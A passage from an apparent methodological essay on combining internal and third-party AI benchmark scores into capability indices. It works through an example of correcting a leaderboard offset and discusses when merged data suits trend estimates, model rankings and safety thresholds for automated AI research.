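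The same auditor could run rivals' models on a developer's private benchmarks without revealing the questions, which would give the AECI the anchors it lacks. One difficulty is checking that the submitted model is the one the company later releases. As a smaller step, Anthropic commits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to host evaluators from several outside organisations and let them monitor key metrics, though monitoring alone wouldn't put one developer's figures on the same scale as another's.

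Keeping the two sets of results apart is the safest policy when they have few anchors. It also allows one set to be checked against the other. A break that appears in both the public ECI and an index built only from internal benchmarks is better evidence than a break in a merged index, which either set might have produced alone. The AECI doesn't quite allow this check because it already contains public scores. Kaplan also keeps pretraining losses from different laboratories separate. Each laboratory measures loss with its own code, so, as oaoage explains, readers can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not the loss values.

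### Admitting one outside score

Suppose a team is deciding whether to include a leaderboard score in its index. It has tested a rival's model, R, on four benchmarks of its own, and from the results it estimates R's capability at 148.0, with a standard error of 2 points. A third-party leaderboard reports that R scored 75% on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. From its own tests, the team estimates that this benchmark has a difficulty of 142 and a slope of 0.1. Taken at face value, the leaderboard score implies a capability of 153.0.

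The team first checks how the leaderboard score was produced. The leaderboard lists the exact model version, effort setting and scaffold, and provides transcripts, in which the team finds no sign of leaked answers or exploits. The token limit is missing, so the team asks the operator and learns that it was higher than in the team's own tests. The higher limit is a reason to expect an offset between the leaderboard's results and the team's, but not to reject the score. If the model version had been missing, the team would have stopped here, because no later step can make up for not knowing which version was tested.

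Next, the team picks four other models from the leaderboard and runs them on the same 500 tasks under its own conditions. It chooses models of different strengths from several developers, including an older one from R's developer, in case the leaderboard's scaffold suits that company's models. The results are:

| Shared model | Leaderboard | In-house | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 47% | 0.32 |
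| B | 60% | 56% | 0.16 |
| C | 70% | 61% | 0.40 |
| D | 78% | 74% | 0.22 |

The leaderboard's results are consistently higher, by an average of 0.28 in log-odds. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, about what variation between single runs would produce on 500 tasks. The team sees no sign that the offset differs between models, but four models are too few to rule this out. The team subtracts 0.28 from R's log-odds, which lowers its score from 75% to about 69% and puts its implied capability at 150.2.

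This conversion adds uncertainty, because R's own gap may differ from the average and the average is itself an estimate. For k shared models whose gaps have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of a new model's gap is

$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} = 0.105\times\sqrt{1.25} = 0.117$$

The conversion has a standard error of 1.2 index points. Because the team estimates the scatter from only four gaps, a 95% interval has to extend 3.2 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, so the conversion alone is uncertain by ±3.7 points. The team widens R's error bar to include this as well as the benchmark's ordinary noise.

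If the four gaps had been −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, their average would have been the same, but the interval would have been about 14 points either way, which is a year of progress at the recent rate. The team would then have left the score out of its index and shown it in a separate column.

Finally, the team refits the index with and without the leaderboard. R's capability is about 148.4 with it and 148.0 without it. Another model, S, is at 148.2 in both fits, so R is ahead of S only when the leaderboard is included. The team can report that the two models are about equally capable, but it shouldn't publish a ranking that depends on one source. The second fit should leave out every score from that leaderboard, since they may share the same fault.

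### Which uses tolerate a merge

Merged data is best suited to measuring broad trends, provided that the mix of sources stays about the same. Suppose outside scores are 5 points too high and their share of the data grows from 20% to 80% over two years. The average error rises from 1 point to 4, which adds 1.5 points a year to the trend. If real progress is 14 points a year, the merged data overstates it by about 11%. That error wouldn't hide the general direction, but it would matter to someone looking for a small acceleration.

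Changing the benchmarks in an index can shift its trend even when the ranking of models stays stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 4,605 scores from Epoch AI, third parties, developers and unattributed sources to track AI prices for a given level of quality. It estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year because the trend depends on the distances between models, which did change.

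A merged index can't reliably rank models with close scores. With errors of about 2 points on each model, R and S would have to differ by more than 5 points before the team could be confident of their order, and an uncorrected offset could reverse even that order. A buyer choosing between two such models would do better to run both on the same tasks.

Safety thresholds are harder still, because a small change in an estimate can change what a company has to do. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly reported in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models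 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's interval for the AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true rate could be above or below 2, and the AECI doesn't measure how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A developer that uses such an index in a safety policy therefore has to decide in advance how to treat the uncertainty. With METR's result, a policy that requires action once the upper end of the interval reaches 2 would already apply, but one that waits for the lower end to reach 2 would not.
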